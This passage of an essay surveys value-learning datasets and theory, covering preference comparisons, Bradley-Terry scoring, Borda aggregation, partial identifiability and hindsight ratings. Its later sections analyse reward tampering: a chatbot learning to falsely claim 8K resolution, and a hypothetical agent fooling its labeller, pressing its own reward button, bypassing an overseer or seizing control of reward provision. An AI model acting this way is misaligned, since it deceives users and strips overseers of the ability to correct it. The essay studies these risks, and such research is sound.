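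A model trained on these pairs gives each scene a number, and is right about a pair if it gives the more pleasant scene the higher number. The best model of 2020 was right 81.9% of the time on the ordinary test set and 67.4% on a harder one, compared with 50% for guessing. The team filled the harder set with the examples that two smaller models had found most difficult. It describes an extra round of checking only for the ordinary set. As with ImageNet-Hard, selecting examples this way can collect wrong labels, which may explain part of the gap. Scores from 2020 reveal little about present models, but the format is still worth examining.

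The team settled the level of detail by assuming that whatever a scene doesn't mention is as usual. Elsewhere in ETHICS, "I broke into a building" counts as wrong, although a firefighter might have a good reason to do it. People can work with this convention because they share an idea of what is usual. An agent that looks for unusual plans will bring about outcomes in which the unmentioned details aren't as usual.

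The labels are also narrower than "good" and "bad". Workers had to rank the scenes from the viewpoint of a typical person from the US, so each label is one person's guess about how another would feel. Only the wellbeing of the person in the scene counts, so getting the last place in a drug trial would count as good, whatever happens to the patient who missed it. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (2024) adds that reducing wellbeing to a single number may miss long-term effects and differences in how people respond.

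One model trained on these pairs learned some absurd ratings. It gave 15.2 to winning $100,000 but only 11.5 to winning $101,101. A cup that was half full got 0.2, and a cup that was half empty got −1.7. The model also rated the death of everyone on Earth as better than a severe car accident. Even a random string of letters gets a rating, because the model has no way to reject an input that doesn't describe an outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues offer the dataset as a test of what a model has already learned about ethics, and consider it too small to teach ethics soundly.

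### Ranked videos

A video contains details that no writer would think to mention, and it has no wording to sway the judge. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, collected 26,670 clips from Reddit and Instagram, about 14 seconds long on average, and removed the sound. Workers then compared the clips in pairs. Six people judged each pair first. If their answers diverged, the team stopped there. Otherwise it asked three more people and kept the pair if at least eight of the nine agreed. This produced 11,038 comparisons for training.

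Workers had to say which clip they thought other workers would find more pleasant. The instructions suggested imagining that they were standing next to the person with the camera, but for fake scenes they were to rate how pleasant the clip was to watch. The two ratings can differ, since a stranger's fall that is funny on a phone may be horrible to see from two metres away, and the label doesn't record which rating a worker had in mind.

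The best model put 86.7% of the pairs in the right order. It ordered whole lists of three or four clips correctly 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Much of this ability came from earlier training on Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions. Without that training, the same model ordered only 63.4% of the pairs correctly. Training on the comparisons helped rather little until the model could recognise what people were doing. This is encouraging for value learning, because videos of people doing things are much easier to get than careful judgements about them.

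For a larger companion set of 61,046 clips, about 13 workers per clip chose the emotions they felt from a list of 27, and the team used the full spread of answers as the label. Joy alone predicted which clip in a pair ranked as more pleasant no better than chance, at 51%, while all 27 emotions together predicted 89.6% of the pairs. A single "happy" tag would have lost most of this information. However, the labels describe only what viewers felt, and the people in the clip may have felt quite differently.

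### Clips of an agent's behaviour

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The team trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games by having people compare clips of the agents' own behaviour. Each record contained two clips, each one or two seconds long, and the judge's preference between them. The team split the label evenly between the clips if the judge found them equally good, and left the pair out if the judge couldn't compare them.

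The judges were contractors, who read one or two sentences about the task and then spent three to five seconds judging each pair. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of this feedback was enough for most of the tasks, and an agent learned to do a backflip from about an hour of it. The team checked the results against each task's own score, which it had hidden from the agent.

This experiment gives some guidance on how long a span each example should cover and what it should be compared with. Judges took hardly longer to compare short clips than single moments, and the clips were considerably more useful. But the two clips in a pair usually began from different situations, so a judge might prefer one because the robot had a better start. Collecting comparisons was also easier than it would be for a value-learning equivalent of ImageNet, because the agent kept producing new clips as its behaviour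 changed. The team found that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in what it had learned.

The contractors, however, were told the goal and judged how well each clip matched it, so they did not have to decide what was valuable. A second or two of film is enough to judge a backflip, and the simulation contained no one a backflip could hurt.

### Comparisons of chat responses

Companies now use the same kind of record, with texts in place of clips, to train chat models. Each record contains a conversation, two possible responses to the last message, and a preference between them. Engineers use many such records to train a reward model to predict which response a human judge would prefer. They then train the chat model to write responses that the reward model rates highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

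One collection, described in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), has nearly 800,000 comparisons from eight sources. GPT-4, a language model, labelled at least 45% of them. The labels also differ in form. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), people rated the responses in one dataset, HelpSteer, on five qualities from 0 to 4, while GPT-4 assessed those in another, UltraFeedback, for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

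*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used only human judges. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on its dataset of 40,476 comparisons. The users' messages come from public collections of chatbot conversations, and 17 language models wrote the responses. Three to five annotators scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and gave a reason in a sentence or two. Those who judged science questions needed a degree in the subject. Annotators could search the internet but could not ask a language model.

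Suppose five annotators score a pair of responses +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3. The team keeps the three closest scores, +2, +2 and +1, and rounds their average to +2. The −3, from an annotator who thought the first response was much better, has no effect on the label. If the three closest scores span more than two points, the team drops the pair, because the question was probably too subjective or some annotators missed something important.

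An annotator's employer may also affect the scores. Annotators from one firm mostly chose scores near +2 or −2, while those from another firm, who worked on languages other than English, more often chose scores near 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first firm trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, though easier questions in the other languages could also explain the difference.

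These records differ from the one about the clinic mainly in that they contain no outcome. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a blood thinner before a dental operation. One response says yes, the other says to ask the surgeon first, and an annotator prefers the second. The record contains both responses and her preference, but nothing about bleeding, blood clots or what the user did. A HelpSteer3 record could not contain such facts, because models generated the responses for the dataset after the conversations had taken place. The people who had asked the questions presumably never saw these responses, so there were no outcomes to record.

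A careful annotator thinks about what might follow from each response before she chooses, so her label mixes a forecast with a value, and a model that learns from the label can't separate them. If she wrongly believes that stopping a blood thinner is harmless, she may give the same label as someone who doesn't care about blood clots. This hardly matters for some requests, such as one for an engaging story, because the text itself is most of the outcome.

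It is also becoming less clear who judges the responses. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models labelled further pairs, guided by labels that people had verified. For the model described in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), reward models ranked the responses first, and human annotators used that ranking as a guide for their own. The developers say this made the evaluations more consistent, but people who start from a model's ranking may also agree with it too readily. *Omni-Reward* (2025) extends the format to images, video and audio, and its annotators identify the respects in which one response is better, but each record still consists of a task and two responses.

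Researchers test reward models on pairs of responses for which they already know the better one. By May 2025, the best models exceeded 95% on RewardBench, long a popular test, and Wang and colleagues no longer consider it useful. Formatting also reveals the answer in some of its pairs. In the mathematics questions, the better responses put the result in a box, while the worse ones put it under a heading. The best models trained on HelpSteer3 reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder test, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above earlier reward models. Newer models may well score higher, but that would only mean they are better at telling which text is better.

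| Dataset | One example | Label | Size | Labellers | Reported accuracy | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS, utilitarianism part | two short written scenes | which is more pleasant for the person in it | about 23,000 pairs | Mechanical Turk workers | 81.9%, or 67.4% on the hard test | other people, later effects |
| Ranked videos | two silent clips of about 14 seconds | which is more pleasant | 26,670 clips | Mechanical Turk workers, mostly in the US | 86.7% of pairs | what came before and after |
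| Clip comparisons of 2017 | two clips of 1–2 seconds | which fits the task better | hundreds to thousands of pairs per task | contractors | measured by task score instead | anything outside the simulation |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | a conversation and two responses | a score from −3 to +3 | 40,476 pairs | more than 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists | 82.4% on RM-Bench, 73.7% on JudgeBench | what people do with the response |

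All four teams left out difficult pairs. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided moral dilemmas on purpose, and the others dropped pairs that judges disagreed about or couldn't compare. This makes the labels more reliable, but an agent choosing between plans will sometimes have to make the kinds of choices these teams removed.

### A list of values given in advance

A single preference doesn't reveal which considerations led to it. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add more labels to each record. It contains two trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and one person's overall preference between them. It also contains that person's answer, for each value on a list, to the question of which trajectory accords with it better. They assume that people rate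 a trajectory τ by a weighted sum,

A(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Aᵢ(τ)

where Aᵢ(τ) measures how well the trajectory accords with value i, and the weights wᵢ are positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the list consists of health and autonomy. Treating the patient without asking scores 10 for health and 0 for autonomy, while asking her first scores 6 and 8. Someone who gives health a weight of 0.8 and autonomy 0.2 rates the two options at 8 and 6.4 and prefers not to ask. Someone who weights both values equally rates them at 5 and 7 and prefers to ask. If a dataset contained only their overall preferences, those preferences would contradict each other. The extra labels show that both people agree about which option is better for health and which for autonomy, so an algorithm can learn one meaning for each value and different weights for different groups.

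This improves on a single label, but somebody has to supply the list. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second paper by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, begins with "a previously identified set of labels for the values" that matter in a given setting. Identifying those values is a separate task, for which researchers use psychological theories, conversations with the people affected, or analysis of texts. If nobody puts autonomy on the clinic's list, no field records it, and a preference for asking the patient looks like an error about health. The people who make the list therefore face the same judgement as those who design any other format for outcomes.

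The paper on societies also assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means, and mentions medicine as a field where they do. But two doctors who both care about consent may disagree about whether a signature on page nine of a form counts as consent. Using a weighted sum also rules out some preferences. The person with equal weights would prefer not to ask the patient once the drug scored more than 14 for health. No positive weights can represent someone who thinks a patient must always be asked, however good the drug is.

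Both papers test their methods in simulated worlds. The second, by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, uses a firefighting scenario and a choice of routes on a network inspired by Shanghai's roads. They cite Soares's value learning problem and write that they know of no proposal that addresses it as a whole.

### Where could the examples come from?

Even after designers had settled every field, they would need to find examples. Past events are useful because their consequences are real, but those consequences take time to appear, so a collection of ten-year outcomes made in 2026 would cover decisions from 2016.

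Designers could instead stage events, such as a mix-up of two consent forms. But a staged kidnapping would only be a performance in which nobody suffers, so designers would be attaching the label "very bad" to something harmless.

An agent in a simulation can cause any number of disasters without hurting anyone, but the simulation contains only what its programmers put there. Soares recounts a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. In a simulation that included every feature people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On real hardware, it turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. Labels for simulated circuits would not have covered this solution, because the simulation would not have included the nearby machines.

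Written descriptions cost little and can cover events that nobody can stage or simulate, but readers fill in whatever the writer left out. Models trained on them can also make strange mistakes. The ETHICS model that preferred the smaller prize rated a meteor that made the Earth explode (−14.7) as less bad than one that wiped out all life on Earth (−16.4).

Many of an advanced agent's most important choices will be about outcomes that have never occurred and exist only as descriptions. De Font-Reaulx points out that the problem grows as a system can influence more. A system that picks the next song only has to know what its listener enjoys, and Spotify can predict this even for unfamiliar bands by using data about many other listeners. But if an outcome has never happened to anyone, there are no reactions to learn from. Nobody would want to collect examples of the worst outcomes either, and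 no one would be left to label human extinction.

De Font-Reaulx's remedy is to infer ratings of new outcomes from more basic values. A system given only the fact that someone gets a flu shot may infer that she likes being vaccinated, so he wants value learning to represent why people value things. The record would then need an eighth field for the judge's reason. HelpSteer3's annotators already write such reasons, in 10 to 50 words. With a reason, one label can cover many more cases, but the reason depends on what the judge knows. If the two-page summary had left out that nobody asked the patient, the nurse in the invented record could have preferred the new drug "because the patient got well".

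## What can ratings and rankings reveal about what people value?

Even if the designers have settled every field of the record, and every judge knows the facts and answers sincerely, the judges' labels may not determine what an agent should do.

The cancer patient has three possible outcomes: no improvement, a two-year remission and a lasting cure. Two judges, Anna and Ben, rank them in that order from worst to best. Anna's utilities are 0, 6 and 10, and Ben's are 0, 2 and 10. The agent can give an old drug, which always brings a two-year remission, or a new one, which cures half of all patients and does nothing for the rest. Both judges value the new drug at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Anna values the old drug at 6, so she wants the agent to use it, while Ben values it at only 2 and wants the new one.

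Both judges rank the outcomes the same way, so no algorithm can tell from their rankings that they want different drugs, even if each judge repeats every comparison a thousand times. Economists call information about order alone ordinal. Cardinal information also includes how much better one outcome is than another, and an agent needs it whenever it can't be sure what its plans will lead to.

### Asking about gambles

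In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices between gambles can supply the numbers missing from a ranking. Suppose "no improvement" is set at 0 and "lasting cure" at 10. We offer Anna either a guaranteed remission or a gamble that brings the cure with probability p and no improvement otherwise, and vary p until she doesn't mind which she gets. This happens at p = 0.6 for Anna, so the remission is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to her, and at p = 0.2 for Ben, so it is worth 2 to him.

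Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, there is a utility function such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. She must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must be transitive. If she ranks A above B and B above C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good to her as B. Finally, mixing the same third gamble into both options, at the same odds, must not change which one she prefers. Her preferences then determine the utility numbers except for the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

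Real judges may not meet these conditions. Someone who accepts no risk of treating a patient without consent breaks the third, because no mixture that includes such a risk is as good to her as a modest result with consent. People also dispute what the numbers mean. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recalls that Savage warned against confusing these numbers with an older notion of utility in riskless situations, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Ben's 2 may mean that two more years matter little to him, or that he likes taking chances. An agent choosing a risky treatment for Ben can use the number either way, but anyone who wants to add Ben's numbers to Anna's needs to know which meaning is correct.

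This method also requires known odds, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's probabilities are objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes. An annotator who compares two answers about a blood thinner isn't given the odds.

### Reading strength from inconsistency

Developers of chat models usually skip the gambles and get their numbers from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each option i a score rᵢ and assumes that

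P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

Two options with equal scores each win half the time. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option wins about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula can distinguish Anna from Ben without gambles because it uses the inconsistency in their choices. Dividing their utilities by five gives Anna scores of 0, 1.2 and 2 and Ben scores of 0, 0.4 and 2. If both choose as the formula assumes, Anna prefers the remission to no improvement 77% of the time and Ben 60% of the time. After enough repetitions, a learner could infer the scores from these frequencies.

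This works only if people are inconsistent in the way the formula assumes. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a counterexample in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error to the same text with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerously wrong advice. Because the frequencies are almost the same, the formula treats the two improvements as about equally important. How often people choose an option depends partly on how easy the choice is, which is different from how much the choice matters.

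The assumption can even get the order wrong. Suppose treatment x seems 1 point better than treatment y to a judge on 70% of days, and y seems 4 points better on the other 30%. She chooses x 70% of the time, although on average she rates y higher by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain that an analyst can learn nothing about preferences from choices alone without assuming something about the noise. They add that an analyst who makes suitable assumptions can "learn" anything. Nobody can check the assumptions directly, because nobody observes utility.

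Large datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, so they can't show how often people choose one option over the other. A reward model can pool comparisons from similar pairs, but its scores then also depend on which pairs it treats as similar.

### What unlimited data would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what a learner could know about a reward function if it had unlimited data and its assumptions about noise were correct. Even then, the reward function is not fully determined, which they call partial identifiability. Their reward functions give a number to every step (a state, an action and the next state), and the value of a history is the sum of these numbers, with later steps counting for less.

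One change that is often undetectable is potential shaping. Suppose a second reward function adds 5 points when the patient enters hospital and takes 5 away when she leaves. Ignoring the discount for later steps, every complete treatment has the same total as before, so ratings of complete treatments can't show whether being in hospital is good in itself. The general form is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

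where s and s′ are the states before and after action a, Φ gives each state a bonus, and γ is the discount per step. This ambiguity does little harm to an agent that only wants the best plan, because shaping never changes which plan is best.

| Data (unlimited) | What they leave undetermined | Always enough to find the best plan in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| exact totals for complete histories | how each total divides among the steps | yes |
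| comparisons of short fragments, with Bradley-Terry noise | only steps that can't happen | yes |
| comparisons of short fragments, without mistakes | the unit, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which ones are zero | no |
| choices between gambles over complete histories | the unit, the zero and how value divides among the steps | yes |
| the behaviour of someone who acts optimally | any change that leaves the same actions best | yes |

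All the data about complete histories also leave open the value of steps that nobody can reach from a starting state.

Judges who make mistakes can reveal more about what they value than judges who never do. A perfectly consistent judge reveals only the order of her preferences, which is why nobody could tell Anna from Ben. If a judge's mistakes follow the formula, their frequency also reveals how far apart the options are in value to her. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

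The last column of the table applies only to the environment that produced the data. Suppose a learner sees only the actions of an expert doctor, who has a drug that works half the time. Her behaviour depends on the average reward of each action. The drug's average is 0 if a cure is worth 10 and a failure −10, if both are worth 0, or if a cure is worth −10 and a failure 10, so all three reward functions predict the same behaviour. In a hospital where the drug works 90% of the time, the averages become 8, 0 and −8, so an agent may value the drug, ignore it or avoid it, depending on which reward function it uses.

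Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data depend on rewards only through such averages, they are compatible with any average reward for any action whose odds have changed. Nobody would believe that a doctor wants her patients to stay ill, but that judgement comes from prior knowledge, which a learner would need as a starting probability, as in Dewey's formula. Comparisons of complete histories avoid this problem because a judge can compare a cure directly with a failure, but they still don't determine the value of anything that was out of reach when people gave the labels.

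These results assume that the learner has the right model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of error. A learner could try to infer both a person's values and how she makes mistakes. But Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that, even if the learner prefers simple explanations, some simple explanations will always fit the behaviour but be useless.

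### Whose order is it?

With more than one judge, a single score for each option has to combine their views somehow. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that training with the Bradley-Terry model combines them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it wins against another option:

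B(a) = average over the options b of P(a preferred to b)

With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores put the options in the same order as their Borda counts.

Suppose 60 of 100 judges rank a new drug first, the standard drug second and no treatment last. The other 40 rank the standard drug first, no treatment second and the new drug last. The new drug wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other options. The standard drug wins 40% against the new drug and 100% against no treatment, an average of 70%, so it gets the higher score even though most judges prefer the new drug. If the designers had left "no treatment" out of the dataset, the new drug would have won, even though no judge ranks "no treatment" first.

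The 60 judges could also get the result they want by lying. If they rank the standard drug last, it wins only 40% of comparisons with each alternative, and the new drug ranks first with 60%. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward such tactics, so a training method that uses it gives judges a reason to lie.

The method also ignores how much each judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and 20 to the rest. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

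If the disagreement has the same random form for every option, the fitted order matches the order of average utilities. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always recover that order. Their partial remedy is to predict a range of scores for each option, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested it on a dataset in which half the labels compared responses for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of cases. One version of the new method did so in 32% of cases when it used average scores, but in 13% when it used scores near the bottom of each range. This version was about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness. Designers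 still have to decide whose view should count when judges disagree, and using the lowest scores favours whoever objects most strongly.

ImageNet's organisers also counted votes, but they could usually check them against a fact, such as the species of a snake. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues draw a similar contrast between perception and preference. When people judge which light is brighter or which sound is louder, there is an objectively correct answer. When people choose a favourite colour, researchers can learn the "correct" answer only from each person's own ratings. In both cases, choices are more consistent when the options are further apart. If most annotators identify a snake correctly and their errors are independent, more votes make the majority answer more likely to be right, whereas more votes about the two drugs only make the estimate of the 60–40 split more precise.

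The contrast isn't complete. Whether a toy gun counts as a gun is partly a matter of convention, and two doctors who disagree about a drug may disagree only about whether it works. Evidence can settle the doctors' dispute, but a preference label doesn't record whether people disagreed about facts or values.

### Rating a forecast

Judges often give their labels before anyone knows what will happen. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish a person's foresight value from a hindsight value. In simplified form, the first is

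foresight value = Σₒ b(o) · U(o)

where b(o) is how probable the judge thinks outcome o is after talking to the AI system, and U(o) is its utility to her. The hindsight value replaces b(o) with a probability that the conversation can't influence. A system that trains on foresight values can raise its score by making people more optimistic, even if their outcomes get worse.

The team tested this with chatbots that advise customers in an online shop. The chatbot could see all the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customers during training and supplied 10,000 comparisons for each task. In one version, the simulated customer judged the advice immediately. In the other, it first made its choice and saw a simulated result, such as whether the television it bought had the resolution it needed. During the first kind of training,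 immediate ratings rose but the customers' actual results got worse. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

The team then recruited 200 people online and gave each version to half of them. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Non-buyers got no new information.

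| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| true utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The team scored true utility as −1 for a useless purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product. They measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product. The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a dataset of immediate ratings would have contained hardly any sign that one was giving much worse advice.

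Hindsight is easy to provide in this shop because each customer has one clear requirement and learns at once whether the product meets it. In the clinic, designers would have to wait two years for the relapse or simulate it. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation at least give the chatbot no incentive to mislead people, because its answers don't affect the simulated results. They admit that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also doesn't protect a judge against a faked scan, which would mislead her as much after the treatment as before it.

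### How far do better questions help?

More labels of the same kind make the frequencies more precise. That helps when each pair has only one comparison, but it can't separate Anna from Ben if both always answer consistently. Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar result for chat models. Two models might differ on only two prompts, with each giving the better answer to one of them. Two people can agree on which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons must pick the same model for both people, and it will be wrong for one of them.

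They conclude that designers should ask a different question. They asked people how much they would pay to get the better response in each pair, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. The labellers reported that each sample took only about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In a small test, people compared two models that differed on three prompts. A method that used these amounts picked the model people preferred overall 90% of the time, compared with 83% for one that used only comparisons.

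The gains in full training were smaller. Both methods matched people's preferences about 51% of the time, little better than guessing. When larger payments counted for more, the payment method scored 57% and the other 53%. The payment method did worse on questions of style. The payments were hypothetical, and the theory assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much she has already spent. Still, asking how much people would pay addresses the right problem, because a comparison alone can't show whether someone is correcting a spelling mistake or preventing a medical error.

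Response times may supply similar information without an extra question. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better. In the earlier example, the judge who chose x on 70% of days would have chosen y quickly on the others, because y then seemed 4 points better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to avoid the wrong conclusion. If someone chooses x with probability p above one half, they infer that she prefers it only if, for every time t,

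F_y(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) · F_x(t)

where F_x(t) is the share of her choices of x that took no longer than t, and F_y(t) is the same for y. Her quick choices of y would break this condition, so the method would draw no conclusion. When the condition holds, no assumption about the shape of the noise is necessary, only that larger differences lead to faster choices.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that response times can also reduce the amount of data a learner needs. For reward functions that are weighted sums of features, the error of ordinary preference learning grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but with response times it grows only polynomially. The paper tests the method on preferences between images. Response times will probably be harder to use with chat answers, since a judge may take longer just to read a long answer.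 *ResponseRank* describes response times as promising but says researchers still lack a reliable way to measure how well a model has learned strength of preference.

Combining different sources can also make it clearer what someone values. Watching the doctor in both hospitals would distinguish the three reward functions, because they predict different behaviour where the drug works 90% of the time. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some reward functions that the other allows. But they warn that most sources leave similar ambiguities when the environment stays the same.

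None of these methods settles how to compare one person's scale with another's. Anna and Ben both rate a cure at 10 only because the procedure fixed it there. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's payments by how much those payments typically vary, which gives someone who cares intensely about every answer the same spread as someone who hardly cares. This may not matter much for their purposes, because they treat the model developer's preferences as the ones that count. A hospital that wants an agent to serve both Anna and Ben would have to decide how much weight to give each scale, and asking them more questions about drugs would not settle that.

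## Does a label point to the event or to the evidence of it?

Suppose Anna and Ben agree about everything, and both label the patient's recovery as good. An agent that receives their labels still has to work out what they were rating. They meant the recovery, but they saw only a clear scan, and the agent received a record that two people had clicked "good". The recovery, the clear scan and the recorded clicks nearly always occur together in the training data.

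ImageNet hardly has this problem, because its labels describe the pictures themselves. A judge who gives a value label means to describe something in the world that caused the picture, and that thing is the label's referent.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose AI pages are mostly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats this as an open problem. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* distinguishes two concepts that an AI could learn from objects a teacher has labelled as strawberries or not. With a sensory concept, which refers to the pixels, the AI could meet its goal by putting a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam. A causal concept refers to whatever produced the pixels, so the AI would need a real strawberry. Arbital's *Value identification problem* gives a medical example in which designers who want a cure for cancer show an AI healthy patients, but the AI receives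 only a pattern of pixels.

Hibbard's agent rates states in its world model rather than percepts, so it would not accept a picture of an event in place of the event itself. But a capable agent's world model also includes the judge, her screen and the button she presses, and the labels could refer to any of them.

### The strawberry and the button

In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an AI has the task of getting a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person, User1, puts objects on the pedestal. Another, User2, presses a button whenever she sees what looks like a strawberry there. Each press labels the scene as a positive example, at the end of a causal chain:

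strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 puts it on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 judges that it is a strawberry → User2 presses the button

The designers intend the label to refer to the strawberry. After training, though, the AI can make objects, such as a plastic strawberry that fools User2 or a small robot that runs to the button and presses it.

If User2 never made a mistake, rules about the strawberry, her judgement and the button would all fit the labels equally well. When she does make mistakes, the wrong rule, the one about the button, fits best. In Yudkowsky's example, User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither the presence of a strawberry nor User2's opinion of the scarf explains this label. Suppose this is one of 1,000 labels, that User2 mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one in another, and that the remaining 998 are correct.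 The strawberry rule then fits 998 labels, the judgement rule fits 999, and the button rule fits all 1,000.

| Rule for a positive example | Labels it fits | What would satisfy it later |
|---|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal. | 998 (99.8%) | a strawberry |
| User2 believes there is a strawberry on the pedestal. | 999 (99.9%) | a strawberry or a convincing fake |
| The button was pressed. | 1,000 (100%) | anything that presses the button |

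The button rule already accounts for strawberries, because they cause User2 to press the button, but a rule about strawberries can't account for banana peels. A rule about a later link in the chain can fit the labels better because it includes everything that goes wrong before that link.

A difference of 0.2 percentage points can decide which rule a learner favours, even if the learner allows for some wrong labels. Suppose it assumes that each label is wrong with probability 0.002. The strawberry rule then gives the pattern of right and wrong labels a probability of 0.998⁹⁹⁸ × 0.002², or about 1 in 1.8 million, while the button rule gives it a probability of 1. In Dewey's formula, the strawberry rule would need a starting probability about 1.8 million times as high as the button rule's for the two to end up equally probable. With 10,000 labels and 20 mistakes, it would need one more than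 10⁶² times as high. More labels of the same quality therefore strengthen the case for the wrong rule, as long as that rule is among the learner's candidates.

An ordinary classifier that receives only pictures of the pedestal can't consider that rule, since it can't represent the button. Yudkowsky therefore expects the problem to appear late. An AI might understand only strawberries during development, and find the better-fitting rule once it is intelligent enough to understand User2's psychology.

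### Testing the rules by experiment

A scientist tests rival hypotheses with an experiment for which they predict different results. The AI could do the same by putting a plastic strawberry on the pedestal. User2 would press the button and the AI would receive a positive label, which would count against the strawberry rule. The AI could then press the button itself while the pedestal is empty. It would receive another positive label, which would also count against the rule about User2's beliefs.

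Both experiments favour the later link because the AI interferes with the chain and then reads the result at its end. They show what produces the label, which the designers already knew, but not what the designers meant. Adding a User3 who watches and can override a wrong label doesn't help for long, because a capable AI could also deceive or bypass User3. It would be safer for the AI to describe both possibilities and ask which one its designers meant, without acting either of them out.

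Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that learns about its goal from its observations. People send it a large reward when something in the world satisfies them, and leave it to find out what that was. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because someone sent every reward the agent has received. The agent then has an incentive to take control of how rewards are sent.

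The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment, including hypotheses about where its rewards come from. It also assumes that the agent initially finds the unintended reading plausible. If designers could make the agent almost certain from the start that rewards stand for something in the world, it might never act on the alternative. But they would have to express that certainty in terms of a world model the agent hasn't learned yet.

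The podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, from Hear This Idea, discusses the main objection, that such agents may not pursue reward. An agent can use rewards to learn how the world works without taking its goals from them. For example, someone who plays a video game for a high score watches the score closely but may not want points that come from cheating. One reply is that an agent will act like a reward maximiser, whatever its deeper motives, if it keeps revising its idea of success to match its rewards and then pursues success. The player who refuses to cheat is a fair counterexample, because his idea of success excludes some of the points he could get.

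The objection is less useful for defending inductive value learning. Designers build a value learner to get its goals from the labels, so they can't also count on it to have goals that the labels don't affect.

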